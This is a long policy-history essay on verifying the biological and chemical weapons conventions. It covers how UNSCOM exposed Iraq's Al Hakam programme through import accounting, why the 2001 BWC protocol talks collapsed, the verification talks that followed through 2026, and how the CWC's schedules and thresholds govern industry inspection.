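The first inspectors to visit, in September 1991, suspected that Iraq had planned Al Hakam as the next stage of a weapons programme. They noted air-defence units around the perimeter, bunker-style buildings, great distances between the working areas, and signs of hasty construction. They also thought the economic case for the products was weak. But they found no evidence of weapons work. They sent samples to one national laboratory, which reported no trace of a biological agent.

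Al Hakam also seemed unsafe for weapons work because it had very little biological containment, the sealed rooms and filtered air that keep dangerous germs away from staff. The inspectors were weapons experts used to the strict safety standards of their own laboratories, so they assumed that nobody would grow dangerous germs in such a building. Iraq later explained that it had accepted a moderate risk of contamination.

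UNSCOM made only one limited inspection of Al Hakam in 1992 and another in 1993. In April 1994 a team of 21 visited 30 biological sites to prepare for regular monitoring. Tim Trevan, a former UNSCOM official, described the team's internal report in his 1999 book *Saddam's Secrets*. *Iraq and Chemical & Biological Warfare* (Guthrie and Perry Robinson, 2007) summarises his account. According to Trevan, the team concluded that Al Hakam could not make biological weapons because it lacked proper containment. The team also cleared three vaccine plants and advised that UNSCOM now knew all there was to know about Iraqi biology, apart from technical oversights. Some of the team's members and UNSCOM's analysts were furious.

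The team recommended further monitoring of the sites, but two of the four plants it cleared, Al Hakam and the foot-and-mouth vaccine plant at Al Dawrah in Baghdad, had made botulinum toxin.

Al Dawrah was harder to identify as a weapons site than Al Hakam because it really was a vaccine plant. A foreign company had built it around 1980 to protect livestock from a disease endemic in Iraq. The weapons programme took it over in September 1990 and, by Iraq's account, made toxin there from November until January 1991. Converting the plant took little more than brick walls and minor adjustments. Inspectors later saw that it could make weapon agents, but they found its original design intact and concluded that it was legitimate. They did no extensive sampling there before 1995.

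UNSCOM inspected various sites that member states had named as suspect, some with supposed underground structures, but none had been part of the programme. Intelligence had not pointed to Al Hakam or Al Dawrah. Inspectors had the locations of both from Iraq's own May 1991 list of civilian facilities, which was false about their purpose.

### The accounts that broke the story

Al Hakam's feed business made little sense even by Iraq's own figures. Rihab Taha, the British-trained microbiologist who ran the plant from 1992, estimated that Iraq needed 200,000 to 250,000 tonnes of single-cell protein a year. The biggest fermenter the plant had definite plans for would have made about 500 tonnes a year.

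200,000 ÷ 500 = 400

Iraq would have needed at least 400 such fermenters. In 1993, its best year, the plant made 9.8 tonnes from brewery waste, roughly a twenty-thousandth of the lower estimate. These figures suggested that feed was not the plant's main purpose, but they could not prove that it had made weapons, because governments sometimes pay for unviable factories.

In autumn 1994 UNSCOM reviewed all its information and tried to draw up a material balance, an account of how much equipment and growth medium Iraq had acquired and where it had gone. Growth medium is a nutrient mixture for growing microbes, and hospitals routinely buy it to identify infections. According to an article from the Middle East Policy Council, the first breakthrough came in late 1994, when UNSCOM found that the import office serving the weapons programme had imported quantities of medium.

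Iraq said the medium was for hospital laboratories. By the figures usually given, it had imported about 39 tonnes, and its hospitals used at most about 200 kilograms a year.

39,000 kg ÷ 200 kg a year = 195 years of hospital supply

Growth medium keeps for only a few years, so no hospital service would sensibly buy so much. The inspectors could trace only about 22 tonnes, and while a bad purchasing decision could explain unused stock, it could not explain the missing stock.

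39 tonnes − 22 tonnes = 17 tonnes missing

The missing part alone would have lasted the hospitals 85 years. *Unveiling the horrors*, a July 1995 news report in Down To Earth, also says 17 tonnes were unaccounted for.

This in effect applied the types-and-quantities test from Article I to supplies instead of weapons. Iraq had cleaned its buildings and destroyed its own papers, but it could not destroy records held abroad. Other governments gave UNSCOM documents that supported the commission's conclusion.

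UNSCOM could not tell from missing medium which microbe somebody had grown on it, and poor records or wartime losses could leave gaps even in an honest account. It therefore relied on the balance together with what it knew about equipment, staff and sites. According to the commission's own account, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, the review strengthened its suspicion that Al Hakam was a weapons plant and that other sites had helped. In April 1995 UNSCOM told the Security Council that Iraq had obtained or sought everything it needed to make biological weapons. Since Iraq could not account for all of it, the commission concluded that at least some had gone to banned purposes.

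### What did not fit an animal-feed plant

Once the inspectors doubted the cover story, they gave more weight to the oddities they had noticed in 1991. Al Hakam covered three by six kilometres. Its designers had copied the layout of the chemical weapons complex, with buildings spaced far apart to make them harder to destroy from the air. The site had dummy bunkers, and its buildings and tanks were painted khaki. Hindawi told inspectors that the wide spacing followed a rule introduced after the war with Iran and made it safer to store solvents. The head of the company that built the plant said there was no such rule.

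The location was also strange for a business, because lorries had to bring in the brewery waste and even the treated water. The plant reported to the Military Industrialization Commission, not the Ministry of Agriculture. Staff processed the brewery waste in fermenters when plain tanks would have been enough, perhaps because the fermenters were already there for another product. In May 1995 the inspectors found more than 400 kilograms of a growth medium that did not suit the declared protein work.

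Farmers disliked the insecticide because the fine powder blew about and did not stick to their plants. In an Iraqi quality test in July 1995, it killed fewer than a quarter of the insect larvae. UNSCOM's laboratories found that most samples lacked the gene for the protein that kills insects, which suggested that nobody had seriously meant to sell the product. UNMOVIC later said that the bacteria may have lost the gene during production, since one colony did carry it. UNMOVIC still accepted Iraq's admission that the insecticide was part of the cover story.

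None of these features was enough by itself to show that the plant made weapons. A government might hide a civilian factory from bombers after eight years of war, or put a badly run farming project under a powerful ministry. Together the features made a strong case, because Iraq needed a separate excuse for each one, while a weapons program would explain nearly all of them.

### Admission, defection and demolition

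On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted for the first time that it had run an offensive biological weapons programme. UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* attributes the admission to the commission's investigations and "irrefutable evidence". Iraq acknowledged making agents in bulk at Al Hakam but denied ever putting them into weapons.

On 8 August Hussein Kamel fled to Jordan. Iraq quickly admitted much more, fearing what he would reveal or perhaps hoping to blame him. It had made agents at Al Dawrah and Al Fudaliyah, an agricultural research centre. It had filled 25 missile warheads and 157 bombs, and said it had destroyed them all in 1991. It also handed over a large cache of documents.

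The inspectors' accounting forced Iraq to admit production at Al Hakam five weeks before Kamel defected, although people often credit his defection with exposing the programme. The defection led to Iraq's admissions about the weapons and the two borrowed civilian sites, which the inspectors had failed to uncover. According to UNMOVIC, there was no sign of Al Dawrah's part in the programme until Iraq declared it that August.

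In 1991, UN chemical experts supervised the destruction of dozens of empty bombs that Iraq had made for biological agents. The experts did not yet understand the significance of the bombs' black stripes and different inner coating, and they accepted Iraq's statement that the bombs belonged to its chemical arsenal.

In October UNSCOM (1995) told the Security Council that it would have to revise some of its earlier assessments. It wrote more bluntly in its 1999 report that Iraq had "very substantially misled" it for four years, and that its favourable findings in that period had generally relied on taking Iraq's declarations at face value.

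UNSCOM stopped all work at Al Hakam in December 1995, and Iraq demolished the complex under UN supervision in mid-1996. Inspectors also had the air-handling system of the Al Dawrah vaccine plant permanently disabled. The plant had produced toxin for only a few months, and disabling it hurt Iraq's farmers. In 1996, once inspectors knew where to look, they took samples from a dump site at Al Hakam and found raised levels of anthrax spores.

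### The inspectors' own lessons

UNMOVIC drew several lessons from these years. Inspectors should arrive soon after a declaration, because Iraq had used the months before the first biological inspection to clean up. They should use more than one laboratory and keep samples in case better tests are developed. A team also needs people who know the site's declared industry. Weapons experts were poorly placed to judge whether Al Hakam's design, staffing and budget suited a feed plant, but a specialist in single-cell protein could have done so.

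UNMOVIC's most useful advice for dual-use sites was to combine interviews with financial and purchasing records, and to look at who worked for whom, rather than rely on samples. A host who expects sampling can scrub the equipment. A large programme also needs money, staff and supplies, and removing all traces of these from offices and suppliers is harder than removing spores from a tank.

UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* says that inspectors need a united Security Council behind them, because Iraq exploited the Council's divisions. They also need to be independent and to look independent. UNSCOM borrowed most of its staff from member governments, which created a strong perception that it was under American influence, and Iraq accused it of gathering intelligence for hostile purposes. UNMOVIC employed its own staff instead.

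UNMOVIC believed that inspections had largely worked and that the inspectors' presence had deterred Iraq from restarting its weapons programmes. But it warned that the power to go anywhere at any time was "unlikely to be a blue print for future inspections". Iraq had accepted that power after losing a war, under sanctions and the threat of force. No government would readily agree to the same terms in an ordinary treaty. Even under those terms, Iraq made its first admission more than four years after the ceasefire.

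Checking purchase records may be the part of UNSCOM's method that would work best in other agreements, because it does not require the right to enter every building. It does require suppliers and their governments to share information. But UNSCOM could also demand explanations from Iraq, and without Iraq's duty to answer, the missing 17 tonnes might have remained unexplained.

### The opposite mistake

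The discoveries of 1995 made it very hard for Iraq to convince anyone it was telling the truth. Inspectors wanted proof that it had destroyed all its agents and weapons, but Iraq had destroyed them in secret and got rid of many of the records. In August 1998 Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either show that Iraq still had banned items or certify that it had complied. UNSCOM refused, pointing out that the Security Council had given Iraq the duty to disclose. The refusal was reasonable after four years of lies, but it left Iraq trying to prove a negative, which UNMOVIC later called "a recipe for enduring difficulties and unending inspections".

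Inspections ended in December 1998 and did not resume until November 2002. In between, foreign governments had to judge Iraqi factories largely from a distance, knowing that Iraq had used such factories as cover before. The British government's dossier of September 2002 named the Al Dawrah vaccine plant, a vaccine institute at Amiriyah and a castor oil factory at Fallujah as facilities of concern. All three had ordinary civilian uses. Al Dawrah's history gave some grounds for suspicion, but what it had made in 1990 was poor evidence of activity there in 2002.

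Gaps in Iraq's accounts added to the fear. The Commonwealth Institute lists about 2,160 kilograms of growth medium among the issues still unresolved when inspections ended in 2003. A much larger gap had helped expose a real programme in 1994 and 1995, but missing material does not prove that a weapon made from it still exists.

Iraq did try to close one gap. In February 2003 it began digging up the range where it said it had destroyed the 157 biological bombs. Inspectors verified the remains of 104, and UNSCOM had earlier verified 24.

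157 − (104 + 24) = 29 bombs unaccounted for

The digging was unfinished when the inspectors withdrew in March, just before the American-led invasion. UNMOVIC judged that Iraq was making a genuine effort, and that any agent in the remaining bombs would no longer be viable even if the bombs were intact. In four months of inspections, it had found no evidence of biological weapons work.

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team, searched the country more freely than any earlier inspectors had. It found no stocks of biological agent, no filled biological weapons and no further facilities from the old programme. The Iraq Survey Group (2004) did report troubling work after 1991, including research into producing growth medium domestically, and suspected that Iraq had hoped to resume the programme one day. But it found no direct evidence that Iraq had used this medium to make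 anthrax after 1991, and according to UNMOVIC it concluded that Iraq's leaders had lost interest in biological weapons after 1996. Iraq had apparently destroyed its stocks in the summer of 1991, before the first inspectors reached Al Hakam.

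## Why the biological convention has no inspectors

The inspectors in Iraq drew their powers from a ceasefire, not from the Biological Weapons Convention, which gave nobody similar powers. While UNSCOM was investigating what Al Hakam had made, the convention's members were discussing in Geneva whether to create a system for inspecting every member state. They worked on the idea for about ten years and gave up in the summer of 2001. The peaceful-purpose exemption caused much of the difficulty. It made nearly everything an inspector might see potentially lawful, and meant inspectors would spend most of their time in drug companies and defence laboratories with legitimate secrets to protect.

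### Yearly reports that nobody checks

The members first tried to make up for the lack of inspectors in 1986, when they agreed to exchange reports as confidence-building measures. The Soviet report of 1987 left out all of Biopreparat, and other members had no procedure for discovering the omission. In 1991 the members expanded the reports to cover biodefence programmes, past weapons work and vaccine plants.

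*The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) called the returns "variable and patchy", because each government interprets the questions for itself and there is no set way to query the answers. In 2002 the British government conceded that the returns' lack of legal force "has had an adverse effect on their success", according to that year's VERTIC yearbook. Outside experts were still asking for a small secretariat to collate and translate the returns so that other governments could read them.

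### VEREX and the problem of purpose

In September 1991 the members asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study verification from a purely scientific and technical standpoint. The group met four times between March 1992 and September 1993 under a Hungarian ambassador, Tibor Tóth. Its task was to look for ways to tell whether a state was breaking Article I. It also had to judge how well each method distinguished forbidden from permitted work, and how much it would harm science, industry and commercial secrecy.

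The Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts' *Report* (1993) covers 21 methods. Some need no visit, such as reading scientific publications, collecting declarations, tracking trade and watching sites by satellite. Others are used on site, such as interviewing staff, auditing records, taking samples, conducting medical examinations and permanently stationing instruments or personnel. The experts agreed that no single method could show whether a state was breaking the treaty, and they considered some "inherently not capable by themselves" of telling forbidden work from permitted work. For example, a satellite image of a fermentation hall doesn't show why it was built.

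Combining methods looked more promising, although the experts warned that it could add weaknesses as well as strengths. One of the five combinations they examined included interviews, visual inspection, equipment checks, audits and sampling. Events in Iraq soon supported this approach, since sampling alone had failed at Al Hakam.

VEREX had less success with the types-and-quantities test. A paper attached to its report said that many of the methods would need agreed lists of agents and amounts, and that such lists were "difficult to construct at this stage". Without them, an inspector who found a freezer full of cultures would have no agreed figure to compare the contents with.

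The experts concluded that some of the methods would strengthen the convention. They did not propose an inspection system, which was outside their instructions.

### What the 2001 draft would have required

In September 1994 a special conference created the Ad Hoc Group, open to all members, to negotiate a legally binding protocol. Its mandate, quoted by Dando and Whitby, called for measures that covered "all relevant facilities and activities" while being "as non-intrusive as possible". SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, counts 24 meetings of the group between January 1995 and August 2001. By 2001 its working draft ran to 343 pages, full of brackets around disputed wording. Tóth, who also chaired this group, issued a compromise text on 30 March. Brugger's *Executive Summary of the Chairman's Text* sets out its terms.

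Each state would have declared whether it had held biological weapons at any time between 1946 and joining the convention, and what biodefence work it had done in the previous ten years. After that, it would have submitted annual reports listing every laboratory with maximum containment, the strictest level of protection against escaping germs. It would have listed high-containment laboratories only if they exceeded a set size and did specified work, such as making vaccines.

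The draft's rules for biodefence were less strict. Each year, a state would have summarised its whole programme but given details only of its larger sites. Defence sites would also have reported how much they held of certain listed agents, in broad bands such as "up to 10 grams" or "10 to 50 grams".

The delegations could not agree on how much of an agent would be too much. Russia wanted to define terms such as "agent" and to let any facility keep small quantities of the listed agents. Brugger reported in *Tóth Issues Draft BWC Protocol, Reactions in Geneva Mixed* that most other delegations opposed the allowance and thought new definitions would amend the convention itself. Tóth avoided the argument by copying the wording of Article I into his text. Inspectors would have learned roughly how much a defence laboratory held, but would still have had to argue about whether the amount was justified.

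A new organisation of about 250 people would have carried out at most 120 visits a year worldwide, between half and three-quarters of them random visits to declared sites. The host would get 14 days' notice and receive no more than four visitors. Only the host could operate the cameras, and it could restrict what the visitors saw to protect commercial or defence secrets. Plants that made drugs and antibiotics would have been exempt from random visits until at least the first review of the protocol, up to five years after it took effect. Biopreparat had made antibiotics, so this exemption would have covered part of the industry that hid the Soviet programme.

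Pearson and his co-authors assumed that states would declare about 2,500 sites in all. If so, even the highest permitted number of random visits would have covered only a small share of them.

120 visits × 75% = 90 random visits a year

2,500 sites ÷ 90 visits a year = about 28 years between visits to an average site

The organisation could also ask about a declaration that looked wrong, or about a site that a state had failed to declare. If letters and a meeting did not settle the matter, and the state did not offer a visit within 21 days, the organisation's Executive Council could vote to impose one at seven days' notice. The remaining visits were voluntary, to help states that asked for advice.

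An accusation of a breach would have led to an investigation, the equivalent of a challenge inspection under the chemical convention. The council would have had 51 seats, and the vote needed for an investigation request would have depended on the subject of the request.

| Subject of the request | Place | Council vote |
|---|---|---|
| A suspect facility | Any member state | Goes ahead only if a majority votes for it |
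| Alleged use of biological weapons | The requesting state | Goes ahead unless three-quarters vote to stop it |
| Alleged use of biological weapons | Another member state | Goes ahead unless a majority votes to stop it |
| A suspicious outbreak of disease | The requesting state | Goes ahead unless two-thirds vote to stop it |
| A suspicious outbreak of disease | Another member state | Goes ahead only if a majority votes for it |

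These voting rules were Tóth's compromise with governments that had feared their rivals would make false accusations to get inside their facilities. The accuser had to win a majority to investigate a laboratory that might be making vaccine or an outbreak abroad that might be natural, the two situations where an innocent explanation is easiest to offer. Under these rules, the United States would have needed the support of most of the council to send anyone to Sverdlovsk in 1979.

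For a suspect facility, the accused state would have had at least 12 hours' warning before the team reached the country, and would have had to open the site within 108 hours (four and a half days) of the warning. The Soviet institutes, by contrast, had months to prepare for the visits of January 1991. Up to 25 investigators could have stayed for 84 hours. The host would have made the final decision on access and could have refused sampling, but it would then have had to make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that it was complying.

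### The American case against it

On 25 July 2001 Mahley told the Ad Hoc Group that the United States could not support the text, "even with changes". The same day, a State Department official said a review in Washington had found 37 problems with it, according to Whitehair and Brugger's *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*.

Mahley's main objection concerned dual-use sites. Negotiators had modelled the protocol on the chemical convention, which he thought was a poor fit for biology. The chemicals one step short of a nerve agent also have commercial uses, but he argued that economics limits the number of plants that make them, and that these plants need recognisable equipment because the chemicals are toxic and corrosive. A government can declare every such plant, and inspectors can visit each one repeatedly. He argued that almost any biological facility of reasonable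 size could be turned to weapons work. He put the number of relevant sites in the United States alone in the thousands, "if not the tens of thousands", and said that the list changed constantly. The protocol would therefore cover an almost random selection of sites, and inspectors would visit a random sample of those. Most visits would also be to the countries least likely to be cheating, because those countries had the most biotechnology.

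He added that tougher rules would not help, because American officials had considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even these would not give useful, accurate or complete information.

Iraq's experience gives this argument some support. The team that visited Al Hakam in 1994 had UNSCOM's powers and still cleared the site. Four visitors who had given two weeks' notice and could not take samples would probably not have done better.

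Mahley also said that visits could harm honest companies. A plant's capacity can show a competitor how large a market the company expects, and the way the company arranges ordinary equipment may be why its costs are low. To protect this information, the company would have to hide a lot from visitors, and an unfriendly government could then cite the concealment as evidence of guilt. Kelly had noticed the same weakness in managed access from the inspector's point of view.

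Mahley also objected on biodefence grounds. The United States had the largest declared biodefence programme of any country in the talks, so it had the most to lose from disclosure. If the protocol exempted small defence sites, a country could cheat at those sites. If it covered every site, Mahley said, the risk to secret defence work would become "truly unbearable". He did not suggest a compromise that the United States would accept.

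### What the supporters replied

Rosenberg had already answered much of this the month before in *US Policy and the BWC Protocol*, her testimony to Congress on behalf of the Federation of American Scientists. She agreed that no inspectors could detect violations of the biological convention with high confidence, but said the negotiators had never aimed for this. They wanted to make cheating riskier and to give an innocent state a way to clear its name.

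She borrowed her account of how visits deter cheating from Douglas MacEachin, a former deputy director at the CIA. Without visits, a government that wants biological weapons will prefer to make them in a legitimate plant, where the equipment and staff need no explanation. Random visits make it more likely to be caught there. The government can move the work to a secret site, but then it has to hide everything there, including ordinary equipment that it should have declared. If another state finds the site, the failure to declare it is a violation, and nobody has to prove what the equipment was for.

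This is a good answer to the problem of purpose because it relies on checking paperwork rather than judging intentions. As MacEachin would expect, Biopreparat and Al Hakam both hid weapons work inside plants with a civilian explanation. But the argument works only for sites that a state must declare, and only if visits are frequent enough to worry a government that is cheating. A government that expected one visit by four people in 28 years might well have kept its weapons work in the legitimate plant, and would probably have worried more about the follow-up questions and investigations.

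Pearson, Dando and Sims disputed Mahley's numbers. The negotiators had meant to list only the most relevant sites, not every site that could conceivably make a weapon. Trial surveys had suggested that Canada would declare 30 to 50 sites, Italy about 40, and the five Nordic countries about 50 between them. Both sets of figures could be right, because Mahley had counted all the sites where a cheat might hide and his critics had counted only those that inspectors would have to cover. The critics had shown that the system was affordable, but not that it would catch a cheat at one of the thousands of undeclared sites.

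Their argument was stronger when they compared the protocol with having none. Governments had only intelligence, press reports and the patchy yearly returns, and the protocol would have added compulsory declarations and a right to ask questions about them. The draft also required yearly figures on exports of some equipment, including certain fermenters, and trade records had done more than swab samples to expose Al Hakam.

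The United States had itself insisted on several of the weaknesses that Mahley complained about. According to Rosenberg, these included the exemption for smaller biodefence sites and the light treatment of drug plants. She blamed a deadlock between US government agencies protecting their own interests. It is hard to defend a government that rejects a text because of exemptions it asked for, but those exemptions were still weaknesses in the text.

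### Drug companies and the trial visits

Rosenberg reported that the American biotechnology industry worried most about its microbial strains. A company may spend years breeding a microbe that produces a drug efficiently. A chemical sample would give a competitor the drug's formula, but a few cells of the microbe could let the competitor grow its own supply. The draft therefore ruled out sampling on ordinary visits. Rosenberg thought the draft protected secrets better than the chemical convention did, and pointed out that many of the same companies were already subject to that convention.

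The Netherlands and Canada had jointly held a trial inspection at a large vaccine plant, and Britain had held one at a pharmaceutical pilot plant. The countries concerned told VEREX that the access they had given had not compromised commercial confidentiality. Evans Medical's experience with its Russian visitors in 1994 suggests the same. However, the hosts in the two trials were friendly governments judging their own exercises, and VEREX thought the protection of business secrets needed more work. The findings also do not show whether the visitors would have noticed a hidden weapons programme.

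The trials did not satisfy the companies whose secrets were at stake. Pfizer had already been inspected in 1994 and resented it. Companies gained nothing from a visit and might be harmed by one, so better safeguards could reduce their objections but gave them no reason to support the protocol.

### Would the protocol have passed without the United States?

In the days before Mahley spoke, more than 50 of the roughly 55 states active in the talks had backed Tóth's text as the basis for a final deal, according to Pearson and colleagues. An official close to the negotiations told Whitehair and Brugger that the United States was the only country at the session that did not support the protocol. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, suggested that the Clinton administration would probably have rejected it too. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated biological weapons policy in Clinton's White House,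 replied that the administration would have "embraced" it.

But in April, before anyone knew the American decision, China, Cuba and Pakistan wanted to keep working from the old draft, with its hundreds of disputed passages. Russia called parts of Tóth's text "unacceptable", and Iran complained that it gave states no way to overturn a refusal to export biotechnology. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Modest Progress* argues that the hard-line non-aligned states were no keener on a protocol than the United States appeared to be. After July they could safely support one, since it was not going to happen. The United States ended the talks, but they might well have failed anyway.

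### The biodefence projects of September 2001

On 4 September 2001, less than three weeks after the talks broke up, the *New York Times* revealed three secret American projects. In Clear Vision, the CIA built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. In Bacchus, the Pentagon built a mock germ factory. In Jefferson, the Pentagon planned to recreate a modified strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had made. The Defense Department said its work was defensive and therefore consistent with the convention, while some experts argued that the projects violated it, as VERTIC reported.

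Jefferson was probably the easiest to defend. A country that fears a new strain has an obvious protective reason to test its vaccine against it, and needs only a small amount of the strain to do so. The exemption fits Bacchus too, since Article I does not ban fermenters or buildings as such, and a government may reasonably want to know how visible a terrorist's factory would be.

Clear Vision raised a harder legal question. Article I makes an exception for protective and peaceful purposes only in its part on agents and toxins. The part on weapons bans equipment "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes or in armed conflict", with no such exception. A defender of the project could say that its builders designed the model for testing, with no hostile purpose. A critic could reply that a copy of a bomb is still designed as a bomb, whatever its owner intends. If the British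 and American visitors had found a working copy of an American germ bomb at Obolensk in 1991, they would surely not have accepted "defence" as an explanation.

The United States had not mentioned the projects in its yearly reports under the confidence-building measures, and it gave no official reason. One plausible explanation is secrecy, because an enemy could learn from a published list of the threats a government is testing which ones it cannot yet meet. But VERTIC noted that the silence added to suspicions that officials knew the work was questionable, and that some people now thought they understood why Washington had opposed the protocol. The draft protocol would have required a yearly summary of all biodefence activities, which should have included these projects, at least in outline. No public evidence proves that this requirement influenced the American decision.

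The Soviet programme was far larger than the American projects, and nobody has shown that the Americans intended to make a weapon for use. But in both cases, outsiders would have had to rely on the government's own description of its purpose. An inspector can more easily believe that a programme is defensive if the government declared it beforehand than if a newspaper uncovered it.

### What came after the collapse

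A few weeks later, anthrax sent through the American mail killed five people. Supporters of the protocol hoped the attacks would change the American position, but officials said the danger only confirmed it. On 1 November President Bush proposed national laws, codes of conduct for scientists, better disease control and a procedure for investigating suspected breaches. Under his diplomats' version of the procedure, an international team could investigate suspicious outbreaks, but questions about a facility could be pursued only by mutual consent.

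The members met in Geneva later that month for their five-yearly review. The American official John Bolton accused four members, Iraq, Iran, Libya and North Korea, of having secret weapons programmes. He also accused Syria and Sudan, which had not joined. The accused members who were present rejected the charge. The Iraq Survey Group later found no stocks in Iraq, but in 2001 the convention offered no way to check any of the accusations.

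Less than two hbefore the conference was due to end, the American delegation offered yearly meetings if the members ended the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. The other delegations were furious, and the delegates adjourned the conference for a year to keep it from failing outright. The members kept meeting for the next two decades but did not negotiate on inspection.

### The talks since 2022

The members returned to verification in 2022, when they set up a working group. The United States (2023) called it "a new beginning". The group has to cover seven subjects, including verification, scientific change, confidence-building measures and help for states under attack.

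In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention, using an AI verification system that everyone could trust. He did not explain how it would work. Software could plausibly help with the methods on the VEREX list that need no visit. For example, it could compare trade figures, scientific papers and declarations to find the kind of mismatch that UNSCOM found in Iraq's imports. Governments would still have to supply the records and explain any mismatches.

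The group held its ninth session in August 2026. Delegations made progress on a mechanism for reviewing new science, including how often it should report, according to *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), by staff of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. They remained deeply divided over transfers of biological materials and technology. Some states want easier access for peaceful purposes, while others insist on their right to refuse exports that might help a weapons programme. The same dispute also divided the talks of the 1990s. The group adopts its recommendations by consensus, so a government that cares mainly about trade can hold up a text on verification until it gets what it wants, and one that dislikes verification can use the trade dispute to delay.

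After August, the group had five days of negotiating time left, and its last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres reminded the delegates that the convention still has no way to verify compliance, as The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reported. He asked them to agree on a report that week so that the Tenth Review Conference could adopt it in 2027. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* describes the delegates as discussing a path towards strengthening verification, so even if the session succeeded, countries would have to negotiate further before any inspector could visit a laboratory.

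## How the chemical convention inspects industry and what it leaves uninspected

The Chemical Weapons Convention makes inspection manageable by attaching weight limits to its peaceful-purpose exemption. A plant that handles more than a set weight of a listed chemical has to report it through its government, and above a higher weight it has to let inspectors in. Inspectors compare the plant with the report, which is far easier than judging what its owner intends. But a site below the weight limits, or one working with an unlisted chemical, may never see an inspector.

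### Three schedules and a fourth group

The inspectors belong to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for UN talks on the Middle East, gives the criteria for the convention's three schedules of chemicals. Schedule 1 covers toxic chemicals, such as sarin, that states developed or used mainly as weapons and that have little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 chemicals could help make a weapon but have some legitimate uses, and industry does not make them in large commercial quantities. Industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk. One is phosgene, a First World War poison gas that factories now use to make plastics.

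A fourth group consists of plants that make unscheduled organic (carbon-based) chemicals. The treaty calls them "other chemical production facilities". Inspectors visit them because their equipment might also be able to make scheduled chemicals. The rules are stricter for plants whose products contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, elements found in many chemical weapons. Countries do not have to list plants that make only explosives or hydrocarbons.

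The treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets the thresholds. Part VII covers Schedule 2 and Part VIII covers Schedule 3 (both from FAS), and Part IX covers the other plants (from the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site).

| Class | Declare above (per year) | Routine inspection above (per year) | Minimum notice | Longest visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 100 g for research or medicine; any amount for protective work | Every declared facility | Depends on the facility | Depends on the facility |
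| Schedule 2 | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other organic chemicals with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

A site has to count the Schedule 2 chemicals it processes and consumes as well as those it produces. For Schedule 3 and the other plants, only production counts, so a factory can buy and use any amount of a Schedule 3 chemical without being declared.

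### The rules for Schedule 1

The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part VI* sets out the strictest rules, which cover Schedule 1 chemicals. A state may have these chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, which excludes the industrial and farming uses that the treaty's general definition allows. It may never hold more than one tonne of them in total or acquire more than one tonne in any year.

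Most production has to take place at one government-approved site, the "single small-scale facility". No reaction vessel there may exceed 100 litres, and the combined volume of all vessels larger than 5 litres may not exceed 500 litres. The production lines may not be set up to run continuously. Inspectors can check these limits even when the plant is idle.

The convention also allows production elsewhere in two cases. One other facility in the country may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes, such as testing gas masks. Any number of approved facilities may each make up to 10 kilograms a year for research or medicine.

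A state has to declare all these facilities, and a new one at least 180 days before it starts work. Each year the state reports how much it expects to make and for what purpose, and afterwards how much it made, used, shipped and stored. At the 10-kilogram facilities, inspectors check that the amounts are "consistent with needs for the declared purpose". This is the same types-and-quantities test, except that the state has to put its need in writing beforehand, whereas UNSCOM had to work out for itself how much growth medium Iraq's hospitals could have used.

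By March 2026, 24 states had declared plans to produce Schedule 1 chemicals that year, according to OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). The list includes the United States, China, India and Iran, but not Russia. A state that plans no production above the reporting limits does not have to file this declaration.

Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year of Schedule 1 chemicals, such as nerve agents, for research or medicine do not have to be declared, and inspectors do not visit them. A university chemist can therefore study how a nerve agent affects an enzyme without any international record of the work. This exemption does not cover protective work, so a defence laboratory that makes even one gram to test a detector has to do so at a declared site. The draft biological protocol would have let states leave out the details of their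 smaller biodefence sites, so the chemical convention is stricter about defence work, where governments are most secretive.

The distinction depends on purpose, however, and a defence ministry might describe the same experiment as research. The 100-gram limit also applies to each facility, and the treaty does not cap the number of facilities. Small laboratories could not realistically break the one-tonne ceiling between them:

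1,000,000 g ÷ 100 g = 10,000 laboratories

They could, though, train chemists and test new compounds, and a weapons programme needs both before it needs tonnes of anything.

National law covers part of this gap. Britain requires a licence to make, possess or use certain very toxic chemicals, and its officials contact about 350 organisations a year for information, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025). But OPCW (2026) reported that only 131 of the 193 members had laws covering all the basic measures the treaty calls for, while 36 had laws covering some of them and 26 had either passed no law or not reported one.

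### Saxitoxin: a rule that got in the way

Some algae produce saxitoxin, a nerve poison. Shellfish take it in as they feed, and people who eat them can die, so food safety laboratories test for it using tiny amounts of the pure toxin. Saxitoxin is also on Schedule 1. Under the original treaty, both governments had to notify the OPCW 30 days before any amount crossed a border, which is too long for a laboratory that needs a reference sample during an outbreak of shellfish poisoning.

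According to the OPCW's edition of the treaty, the members' change to the rule took effect on 31 October 1999, two and a half years after the convention came into force. Under the new paragraph, a government may give notice as late as the day of the transfer if the transfer is of 5 milligrams or less and for medical or diagnostic purposes. The change barely weakened security, because 5 milligrams is a twenty-thousandth of what a research laboratory may make in a year without telling anyone.

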